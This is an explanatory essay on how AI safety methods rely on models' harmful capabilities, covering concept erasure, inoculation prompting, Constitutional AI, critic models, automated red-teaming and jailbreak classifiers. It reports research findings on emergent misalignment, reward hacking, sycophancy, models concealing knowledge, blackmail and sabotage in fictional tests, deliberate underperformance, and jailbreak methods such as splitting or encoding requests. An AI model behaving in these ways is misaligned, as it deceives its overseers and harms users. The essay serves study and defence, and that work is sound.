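Image generators give negative guidance its widest use. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture is left. At each step it predicts which part of the current image is noise. Write ε(x, t) for its prediction at step t when it has no text to go on, and ε(x, c, t) for its prediction when the user has described the picture as c. The difference between them is what the description contributes. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique, exaggerates that contribution by using

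ε(x, t) + α[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

with α greater than one, which makes the picture follow the description more closely.

A minus sign in front of the bracket pushes the picture away from a description instead. Users need this because image generators handle the word "without" badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nineteenth-century gentleman without a moustache, whom Stable Diffusion almost always draws with one. The user gets a better result by entering "a moustache" as a separate negative prompt. Schick and colleagues asked their model for rude text and subtracted it for a similar reason, because a sentence saying that a text is not racist also suggests that the text has something to do with racism.

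Koulischer and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to just change the sign of ordinary guidance. Ordinary guidance pulls harder the further the picture is from its goal, so the reversed version pushes hardest on pictures unrelated to the unwanted thing and more weakly on those close to it. Their correction multiplies the push by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the unfinished picture is turning into the unwanted thing. When p is 1 percent the multiplier is about 0.01, and when p is 90 percent it is 9. The method estimates p by comparing the model's ordinary predictions with those of a model of the unwanted class, so it becomes more accurate by using the unwanted capability more.

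Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues designed to keep sexual and violent content out of pictures, uses both kinds of guidance at once. Its prediction is

ε(x, t) + λ[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)] − μ[ε(x, n, t) − ε(x, t)],

where c is the user's prompt and n is a list of unwanted things. The weight μ varies across the picture and is above zero only where the prediction for the unwanted content overlaps with the prediction for the prompt, so the rest of the picture stays much as it was.

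If the model has not learned what the phrases in n mean, they do not change its prediction, so the last bracket is zero and nothing is subtracted. The push can also disappear when the model does know the phrases. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) proves that the most common form of negative prompting stops pushing the output away when the prompt and the negative prompt lead to the same prediction.

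### Training the subtraction into the weights

Anyone who has a copy of an image model can switch off guidance that runs while it draws. Erased Stable Diffusion is an attempt to make the change permanent. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep the original model frozen as a teacher and train a copy of it to make the predictions that the original would make under negative guidance. They wanted each picture x to become less likely according to how strongly the original model associates it with the concept c:

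P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η,

where η sets the strength. Nobody has to train a classifier to supply P_old(c|x). By Bayes' rule it is proportional to P_old(x|c)/P_old(x), and a model that can draw the concept already contains both of those. Written in terms of noise, the target for the copy becomes

ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η[ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)].

The method thus recognises the concept by using the original model's ability to draw it. The developer supplies only a name, such as "nudity", and the copy generates the half-finished images it is trained on.

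If the original model never learned the concept, naming it doesn't change the model's prediction. ε_old(x, c, t) then equals ε_old(x, t), so the bracket is zero for any η and the target is the original's ordinary prediction. The copy starts with the same weights and already makes that prediction, so training has nothing to correct. This does no harm when the concept is absent. But the bracket is also zero when the model can draw something without connecting it to the name the developer typed, and training then leaves that ability intact.

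Gandikota and colleagues tested the method with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's images and in 134 of the treated model's. The erasure took 1,000 small training steps. A later version of Stable Diffusion, which its developers had retrained on filtered data using 150,000 hours of computing time, still produced 417 such images.

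Stronger erasure did more damage to the model's other outputs. With η at 1, the treated model produced 83 percent less nudity, and a separate classifier became 7 percent less accurate at identifying ordinary objects in its pictures. With η at 3 the figures were 88 and 14 percent, and with η at 10 they were 92 and 34 percent. Erasing "French horn" removed almost every recognisable French horn, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy on nine other kinds of object from 76 to 49 percent. Erasing "church" mainly removed the crosses from the buildings, and the classifier still recognised more than half the pictures as churches. The bracket contains whatever the word adds to a picture, which may not be everything that makes up the object.

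The treated model works without its teacher, and Gandikota and colleagues describe the concept as permanently removed and the weights as safe to share. In their tests, the model rarely draws the concept when people ask for it in the usual ways. They do not measure how much more training it would take to bring the concept back.

In *OBLIVIATE* (2026), Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues adapted the method to image generators that build a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. Applying the method directly failed because, if the teacher generates one picture with the prompt and another without it, the two soon have little in common. The difference between the teacher's predictions then reflects the pictures more than the concept. In one trial, training on such differences ruined the model's pictures well before it erased the Coca-Cola brand.

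The solution was to have the frozen teacher draw the unwanted picture first. The teacher then predicts each token of that picture twice, with and without the prompt, and the copy learns from the difference. On a set of prompts designed to get around erasure, the rate of nudity in one model's pictures fell from 92 to 3 percent. The method now needs the teacher's ability both to draw the example and to mark which parts of it carry the concept.

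### The same subtraction in language models

Eldan and Russinovich published a counterpart for text in 2023 under the title *Who's Harry Potter?*. They wanted a Llama 2 model to forget J. K. Rowling's novels, and they began by training a copy of it further on the novels, so that it knew them even better. They then compared the scores that the two models gave to each possible next token and computed

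v_target = v_original − α max(0, v_reinforced − v_original).

Tokens whose scores rose with the extra training are probably specific to the books, so the formula lowers their scores and leaves the others unchanged. After "Harry's best friend is", the score for "Ron" falls relative to those for more ordinary names. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the original model on these targets. They also had GPT-4 list names and terms peculiar to the books and suggest bland replacements, so the method used a third model with knowledge of the stories.

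Erasure of Language Memory comes from Gandikota's group and is closer to Erased Stable Diffusion. It uses the language model as a classifier of its own text. The model assigns probabilities to a passage twice, once after an introduction that presents the writer as an expert in the dangerous subject and once after an introduction that presents the writer as a novice. If the passage is more likely after the expert introduction, it probably contains the knowledge to be erased. The training targets shift probability from the expert's words to the novice's, and a further loss term keeps the model fluent when asked about the erased subject. Here too the frozen original model is the teacher. If it could not predict how an expert's writing differs from a novice's, both introductions would give the same probabilities and the training targets would have no difference to build on.

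Ilharco and colleagues moved the subtraction from a model's outputs to its weights in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tune a model on the unwanted behaviour and subtract the old weights from the new ones, which gives a list of changes that they call a task vector. Subtracting that vector from the original model moves it in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_original − λ(θ_tuned − θ_original).

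When they made a version of GPT-2 toxic and subtracted the change, the share of toxic text in the original model's output fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. (Steering methods subtract a direction from a model's activations instead, while it runs.)

A task vector differs from the other corrections when the original model lacks the capability. Fine-tuning would then add the capability, so the vector would not be zero, whereas the bracket in Erased Stable Diffusion would be. But subtracting that vector from the original model would remove nothing, because the capability was never there, and could disturb whatever else those weights do. Whether or not the original model has the capability, the developer must first build a model that nobody wants, such as the toxic version of GPT-2, which was far more toxic than the model it was used to improve.

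### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Training data sometimes teach a useful skill together with a bad habit. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the bad habit to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Two groups developed the method independently and gave their papers the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. A model trained on these answers picks up both traits. When Tan and colleagues put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

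They think this happens because training changes a model in proportion to how much the examples surprise it. A common measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the example answer. Suppose a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The surprise drops from 6.9 to 0.1, so the model learns very little about Spanish from the training. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them. The instruction can lower the surprise only if the model already knows what Spanish is and how to write it.

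Tan and colleagues tested that condition. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used these sentences as inoculation prompts for the same kind of data. "You are Bob" now kept the model from picking up Spanish about as well as a plain instruction did, though it had no such effect before the model had learned about Bob. "You are Alice" worked much less well against capitals, and it is unclear why. In another test, a prompt that closely resembled a working one but did not mention the bad behaviour had no effect. So an inoculation prompt depends on the model knowing what it means, and a developer can teach the model that meaning first.

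The more practical use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user have later praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to such training data, the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared, although the models still wrote insecure code. When someone had planted a secret trigger in the data, a prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" protected the model. The model could identify the token from that description, so the developers did not need to know the trigger.

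If inoculation works by drawing out the bad behaviour, prompts that draw it out more strongly should prevent it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by measuring how strongly each prompt brought out a behaviour before training and how well it prevented that behaviour when used in training. The correlation was 0.90 for relying on a misleading shortcut when judging restaurant reviews and 0.69 for insulting replies to online posts. It was 0.57 for both sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (here, code written to pass the visible test without solving the problem).

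These figures support the idea but overstate it somewhat, because Wichers and colleagues included neutral and unrelated instructions, such as one to answer in English. Those instructions neither bring out the behaviour nor prevent it, so part of each correlation shows only that relevant prompts work better than irrelevant ones. For sycophancy, only prompts that brought out the behaviour worked, but three that brought it out strongly worked poorly.

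Results from one model, Qwen 2, contradict the idea more seriously. It had finished pretraining but had not yet learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts got it to write reward-hacking code. The prompts still worked as inoculation, and with two of the four, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every example it learned from was a hack. Perhaps it learned to follow the instructions during the same training, since the examples taught that as well, but Wichers and colleagues did not test this. If so, inoculation would depend on what the model can do during training rather than at the start.

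Inoculation changes what a model tends to do much more than what it can do. Tan and colleagues could easily bring the unwanted traits back with other prompts, in one case by telling the model that it writes secure code, so they distinguish inoculation from unlearning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using training data that lead a model to take on the character of Hitler when a question is in a particular format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to such questions. When they inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, most of the resulting models almost never gave that name. But with the same instruction present at the time of use, the rate was close to 100 percent. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often brought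 the Hitler character back.

The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered misaligned replies. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had written itself, the exact inoculation prompt later produced misaligned replies 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when another model had written the answers. Similar and opposite prompts had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models, which also learn from their own output during that training, so the 12 percent figure is probably the better guide to practice.

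### Guidance on a model that has partly forgotten

If negative guidance depends on the capability, it should work less well on a model that has lost some of it. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, came close to testing this directly. They took versions of Stable Diffusion that an unlearning method, applied at four strengths, had trained away from unsafe pictures, and added two kinds of guidance with ordinary negative prompts. One was Safe Latent Diffusion, and the other was SAFREE, which adjusts the model's internal representation of the user's prompt when it comes close to a list of unwanted phrases. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which a detector found nothing unsafe in the picture.

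| Strength of unlearning | Violence: unlearning alone | with Safe Latent Diffusion | with SAFREE | Nudity: unlearning alone | with Safe Latent Diffusion | with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 18.7 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 56.8 |
| Weak | 61.3 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| Strong | 75.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 84.2 |
| Strongest | 60.7 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 93.7 |

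The violence results follow the prediction closely. Guidance helped a great deal after the weakest unlearning, less at each step up, and did slight harm after the strongest. Safer models have less room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the weak and the strongest unlearning left almost the same share of safe pictures, about 61 percent. Guidance then added 15 to 18 points in the weak case and took away 5 to 7 in the strongest. The strongest unlearning had also badly distorted the model's pictures, which may account for some of the difference.

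The pattern is less regular for nudity. After strong unlearning, Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of safe pictures from 92.6 to 93.7 percent, while SAFREE lowered it to 84.2 percent. With only 95 prompts, that is one more safe picture for Safe Latent Diffusion and eight fewer for SAFREE. After the strongest unlearning, both methods helped a little.

Shin and colleagues attribute the failures to the unlearned model no longer responding to the names of the things it should avoid. But the model could still produce pictures of those things, so it still represented them internally. They recovered an internal representation of the concept from the unlearned model and used it in place of the written negative prompts. After strong unlearning, the share of safe pictures rose to 97.9 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion and 96.8 percent with SAFREE. After the weakest unlearning, it rose from 48.4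 to 93.7 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 56.8 to 94.7 percent with SAFREE.

The pictures also moved further from what the original model would have drawn. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity to the original's pictures was 0.696 after strong unlearning alone. It fell to 0.560 and 0.557 with the recovered representation, but only to 0.677 and 0.652 with written negative prompts. The improvement in safety may therefore come partly from a stronger push in general, not only from a better aimed one.

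A comparison across settings partly resolves that doubt. The most lightly unlearned model, guided by the recovered representation through Safe Latent Diffusion, produced safe pictures for 93.7 percent of the nudity prompts, with a similarity of 0.712. Strong unlearning without guidance gave 92.6 percent and 0.696. On both measures, leaving more of the concept in the model and using it for guidance did at least as well as training more of it away. The result also means that the unlearning had broken the link between the concept and its name without removing the concept.

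## Self-critique: a model judges and rewrites its own harmful answers

Self-critique requires a model to connect harmful things with their names, because it has to check its own answers against words such as "unethical" or "illegal". A model that has lost the connection for a particular harmful thing can't follow an instruction to look for it, even in its own answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used self-critique to train an assistant to be harmless without having people label any answers as harmful. People supplied only a few worked examples and a short list of written principles, called the constitution.

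### From harmful draft to reward

The process starts with a helpful-only model, which learned from human ratings of helpfulness alone and so tends to do whatever users ask. (Such models also supply attacks and training data for other safety methods.)

Suppose a café owner asks for an online review of her own café, written as if by a customer. The helpful-only model writes a warm review. A program then instructs the same model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and the model writes that the review would mislead readers. The program next instructs it to rewrite the answer, and the model suggests a card by the till inviting real customers to leave reviews. The program runs critique and revision four times, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. It then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the request paired with the revised answers, without the critiques.

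In the second stage, the newly trained model generates two answers to the request, perhaps (A) a flat refusal and (B) the suggestion about the card. Another model compares them to choose which better fits a principle. If it gives "B" a probability of 0.6 and "A" 0.15, the label for B is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15), or 0.8. Many such labels are used to train a preference model that scores individual answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score higher.

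| Step | Model that does it | Knowledge of the harm it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the request | Helpful-only model | Production, though the answer need not work |
| Criticise the answer | Helpful-only model | Recognition, put into words |
| Revise the answer | Helpful-only model | Recognition, plus production of something harmless |
| Learn from the revisions | Pretrained model | None beyond what the examples contain |
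| Write two new answers | Model trained on the revisions | None, as long as the answers differ in harmfulness |
| Compare the two answers | Usually a pretrained model | Recognition only |
| Score answers during reinforcement learning | Preference model | Recognition, learned from the comparisons |

Only the first step requires the model to produce a harmful answer, and that answer doesn't have to work. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The answer couldn't have helped anyone hack anything, but the model's critique points out the invasion of privacy, which is enough to produce a good revision. So the loop needs a model that will attempt a harmful answer and can recognise it as harmful, even if the model can't give one that works.

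The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, even though the largest model's critiques (52 billion parameters) were often inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but large ones did about as well, so a large model can apparently use its knowledge of the harm without first writing it down.

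Crowdworkers judged the finished assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels of harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasion.

On 438 pairs of answers, larger models picked the better answer more often, and reasoning in writing first improved their accuracy further. Bai and colleagues expected models somewhat larger than theirs to match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

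### Finding a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied flaws in summaries rather than harmful content. They trained each model to write summaries, detect flaws in summaries and describe those flaws. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise them grew faster than the difficulty did. Readers found 45 percent of deliberately hidden flaws with the help of a model's critiques and 27 percent without it.

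Saunders and colleagues then compared the model's ability to find flaws with its ability to state them. The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose the better one by two methods. The first used the model's own yes-or-no judgment of whether each summary had a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, after people had rated how serious each critique was. If the first method picks better summaries, the model's judgment contains information that is missing from its critiques.

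The gap appeared for summaries and showed no sign of closing as models grew. It ran in the same direction for logic puzzles but was reversed for addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues take the gap in summaries as a sign that models know things they don't put into words. They also mention the less interesting possibility that a model might recognise a careless worker's writing style and mark the summary down without finding a flaw.

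Training can make a model find many more errors than it ordinarily would. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to find errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, recorded them and ranked critiques of the result. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced programmers paid to review the same code. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many as CriticGPT did. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so some of the improvement probably came from knowledge that ordinary training had left unused.

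Critics trained without the inserted bugs did far worse. Here people supplied the knowledge of how to produce the flaws, and the model learned to recognise them from their examples. CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs than human reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues ran their critic model on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. People confirmed a substantial problem in 24 percent of the answers it flagged. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated answers the first had called flawless that poorly only 6 percent of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only flagged answers and the critique may have swayed the reviewers.

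More recent work suggests that a better critic doesn't always lead to a better answer. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compares a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 32 billion. The larger critic found more errors, but the final answers hardly improved, partly because the revising model didn't use all the extra information. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a small model's critiques improved a larger model's answers on both reasoning and alignment tasks, although poor critiques could cancel the benefit.

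A strong critic can improve an answer by writing part of it. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 criticised a coding model's work on 50 problems. When the critic gave detailed advice, the coding model copied more than 30 percent of its final lines from the critic on 23 of the 50 problems. An improvement of this kind is little evidence of how much a critic could help by only recognising faults.

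### Correcting oneself without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their own answers to reasoning problems with no outside information. The models struggled to improve the answers and sometimes made them worse.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often fix steps along the way but are worse at reviewing finished work. *Double-Checker* (2025) tested two such models on competition mathematics. They wrote informative critiques of their own solutions in 0 and 8.5 percent of cases, and their scores rose by 1.6 and 0.8 points. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a coding model's first answers improved after training on critiques, but having the model write 64 critiques of each of ten candidate solutions didn't improve its results further.

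Those models are small, and much stronger ones now exist. Still, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that even the strongest general-purpose models could pinpoint the first mistake in only a minority of long tasks, though this is harder than noticing that something went wrong. *AhaPro* (2026) cites evidence that models correct errors better once someone tells them where to look. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the benefit depends on the task, since models can check an answer against explicit constraints. Training also helps. *ReCrit* (2026) rewarded a small model for improving its answers, and its average accuracy after critique on science questions rose from 38 to 51 percent.

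The claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong for current models, but they are still unreliable when they review a finished answer without help. This matters less for the fake café review, because the critic can see the problem in the request and knows from the principle what to look for. A dangerous error in an otherwise sensible answer about medicines is harder to catch, like a mistake in a proof.

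### Not knowing and not saying

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks for a herbal remedy for low mood, and the model suggests St John's wort, which can make warfarin less effective. When the model critiques its answer, it may miss the problem because it never learned about the interaction. It may also be able to describe the interaction correctly if asked, but comment only on the answer's tone. The critique may be the same in both cases. In Constitutional AI, either failure can leave the bad advice in the revision, and fine-tuning then trains the model to give it.

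More self-critique can't fix the first failure. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, internal feedback can't identify the missing information. A critic with different training might supply it.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second failure. Phan and colleagues planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models. In 55 to 78 percent of school mathematics problems, the models carried the error through to the end of their reasoning and then gave the right answer. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6 percent. The models seem to have detected the error without writing that they had. Phan and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the models' activations in these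 runs and in ordinary ones. Adding that difference to the models' activations made them better at detecting errors.

The models did far worse on their own errors than on planted ones, recovering in at most about 11 percent of cases by Phan and colleagues' figures. The likely reason is that a model would rarely make the planted errors itself, whereas its own errors come from things it gets wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that many models reliably corrected planted errors. For the same reason, that result probably overstates how well models catch their own.

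Asking the critic directly can often distinguish the two failures, because a critic with knowledge of warfarin will usually answer correctly. The test fails if a model deliberately hides its knowledge, which would be especially hard to notice in work that no human could check. A critic that has the knowledge but doesn't report the problem needs training or prompting to do so, as CriticGPT did. If the knowledge is missing, the critic has to learn more about the harm, and for a subject such as nerve agents that means acquiring more of the target capability.

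### Changing what a model tends to do

An obvious objection is that self-critique, like inoculation prompting, is meant to change a propensity, not remove a capability. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would discuss harmful requests and explain why it objects to them, so the method hasn't failed if the assistant can still do harm.

The objection is correct, and it limits what Constitutional AI can show about removal. The method is evidence that selectively changing a propensity requires a model that recognises the harm. This doesn't have to be the model being trained, since a separate model already makes the comparisons in the second stage. A developer could also reverse the method by writing principles that favour the worse answer, as with the reversed toxicity score in drug design. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their methods make it easier to train pernicious systems.

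### Current practice

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind its principles and keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It lists several of Anthropic's Claude models among its authors. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers.

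*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such training set that doesn't begin with harmful drafts. Claude invented users facing ethical dilemmas and wrote advice for them under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reviewed each conversation against the relevant section and rewrote the advice. The researchers tested whether the trained models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when given the chance in fictional situations. Misbehaviour fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent, but only to 19 percent when the researchers left out the final rewrite.

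Nearly all the benefit thus depended on revising an answer that was already meant to be good. The step combines judging with rewriting, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4 for this work because Opus was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour, which suggests that a critic's tendencies can matter as much as its ability.

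OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training a model to do the judging while it answers users. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then shows the model the relevant safety policy alongside each request and collects answers whose reasoning refers to that policy. Another model that can see the policy filters the answers. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts before fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to recall it. Reinforcement learning then improves the model's reasoning. Constitutional AI, by contrast, uses its principles only to help produce the training data and doesn't teach the assistant their text.

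In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to pay for something without the police tracing it, and disguises the request by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and refuses. A model that couldn't decode the message couldn't have helped the user either, so the skill that makes the refusal possible also creates the risk. The model has to keep that skill for as long as people use the model. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for still more understanding, because OpenAI wants models to exercise judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

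## Harmful test prompts and training examples written by models

No matter how well a developer trains a model to judge requests, the model will still give some harmful answers, and the developer wants to find them before users do. Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model behave badly. People first did this by hand, which limited the number of failures they could find. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the search with three models. A red model writes questions, a target model answers them, and a classifier marks the harmful answers.

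The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The red model, which wrote the test questions, was also Gopher, with a different prompt. In the simplest version, the prompt was the heading "List of questions to ask someone" followed by the number 1, and the model continued the list. Perez and colleagues collected half a million questions this way. The classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7 percent, as offensive.

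They then used these failures to look for more. In one method, they put five earlier questions in the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. In another, they fine-tuned the red model on the successful questions. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the red model when the classifier rated a reply as probably offensive and penalised it for straying too far from its earlier writing. The table compares the questions these methods produced with those that paid human adversaries had written for an older dataset.

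| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Offensive questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, simple prompt | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Gopher, with earlier questions as examples | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Gopher, fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Gopher, reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Gopher, reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3 | 18.9 |
| Smaller Gopher (7 billion parameters), simple prompt | 4.3 | 4.8 |
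| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 35.6 |

The 42 percent is less impressive because, with a weak penalty, the red model mostly repeated one kind of question that worked. The word "invisible" appeared in 78 percent of its questions, as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

### What each model has to know

The red model needed very little knowledge of harm. Most of its questions were innocent, and the chatbot was sometimes rude anyway. When asked about its pet peeve, for example, it complained about people who ask stupid questions. Perez and colleagues did not tell the red model to provoke threats, insults and profanity until they moved on to whole conversations. That task required knowledge of what those were.

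The target model must be able to produce offensive replies, or there would be nothing to find, and the classifier must be able to recognise them. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on conversations that people had labelled. It was right about 85 percent of the time on labelled examples, so some of the 18,444 replies it flagged were probably harmless, and it probably missed some offensive ones. Some harms could be found without a trained classifier. To find leaked training data, a program searched for replies that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, and it found 1,709.

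Innocent questions were enough because the failures were common. If only one ordinary question in ten million drew out a dangerous answer, half a million such questions would have about a 5 percent chance of including one that did. To find failures that rare, the red model has to target its questions, and for weapons that takes some knowledge of weapons and of how people get past refusals.

### Training classifiers on harmful text

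Anthropic's researchers faced this problem when they built classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that check the user's input and the guarded model's answers, and can cut an answer off partway. The researchers begin with a list of forbidden and permitted subjects, which they call a constitution, like the list of principles in Constitutional AI. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining school chemistry.

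A helpful-only model then writes questions on these subjects and both harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out refusals, because even a helpful-only model occasionally declines to answer. Further steps translate the text, reword it and apply known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognize disguised harmful text. A helpful-only model also writes new attacks. These attacks and the harmless questions added to balance them usually made up less than 2 percent of the training examples, and the researchers left them out of a later version.

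Helpful-only models also provide the reference answers for grading. The researchers had such a model answer each test question and listed the main points of its answers. In their human red-teaming, an attack counted as successful on a question if the resulting answer scored at least half as well against that list as the helpful-only model's own answers.

Writing reference answers for grading probably requires more of the capability than writing training examples does. A classifier should block even a flawed recipe for a nerve agent, so flawed recipes may be good enough to train it on. But if the reference answers are vague or wrong, the grader can't determine whether an attacker has extracted anything dangerous.

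Sharma and colleagues do not publish the number of training examples, but classifiers trained on more of the data caught substantially more attacks. Adding harmless examples from the permitted list also improved robustness by over 40 percent. This helped because the researchers had limited how often the classifiers could block innocent requests, and a classifier that is poor at separating harmful from harmless text must let more attacks through to stay within that limit.

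They tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the helpful-only model gave. But the prototype refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

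A later version of the classifiers covered only chemical weapons and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model blocked over 95 percent of attacks with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. This version did not go through the same human red-teaming, so its results are weaker evidence of how well it resists determined attackers.

The classifiers' mistakes are some of the better evidence that recognising harm takes knowledge of the subject. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from a general exam, but 26 percent of those from a much harder graduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. A classifier that knows little chemistry apparently cannot reliably distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

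*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this design but kept the same kind of synthetic training data. Attackers had learned to split a request into innocent-looking pieces, or to have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the question. The new classifiers therefore read the question and answer together. The first classifier uses very little compute because it reads the guarded model's activations. It screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent to a larger classifier.

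In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal and cost about a fortieth as much as running a single large classifier on every exchange. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious weakness, an attack that worked on more than five of eight test questions. They had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on a system of the older design. At that rate, the expected number in 198,000 attempts is three or four, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The improvement in security is therefore less certain than the reductions in cost and refusals.

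### Keeping an unrestricted model

A developer can't always use its finished model for this work, because models with safety training typically refuse to help with red-teaming. To compare many models as attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) first trained 22 of them to stop refusing, which took close to 1,500 harmful examples. Thorough safety training therefore makes a model less useful for testing other models, unless the developer reverses it or keeps a version without it.

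Developers also need a helpful-only version of a model to measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so the test didn't show what it could do. The helpful-only version tried but fell well short of what such a campaign would require.

Even a helpful-only model might hold back. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of checking for this when it tested that model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search 1,000 transcripts from a helpful-only version, two partly trained versions and the final model for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low-effort work.

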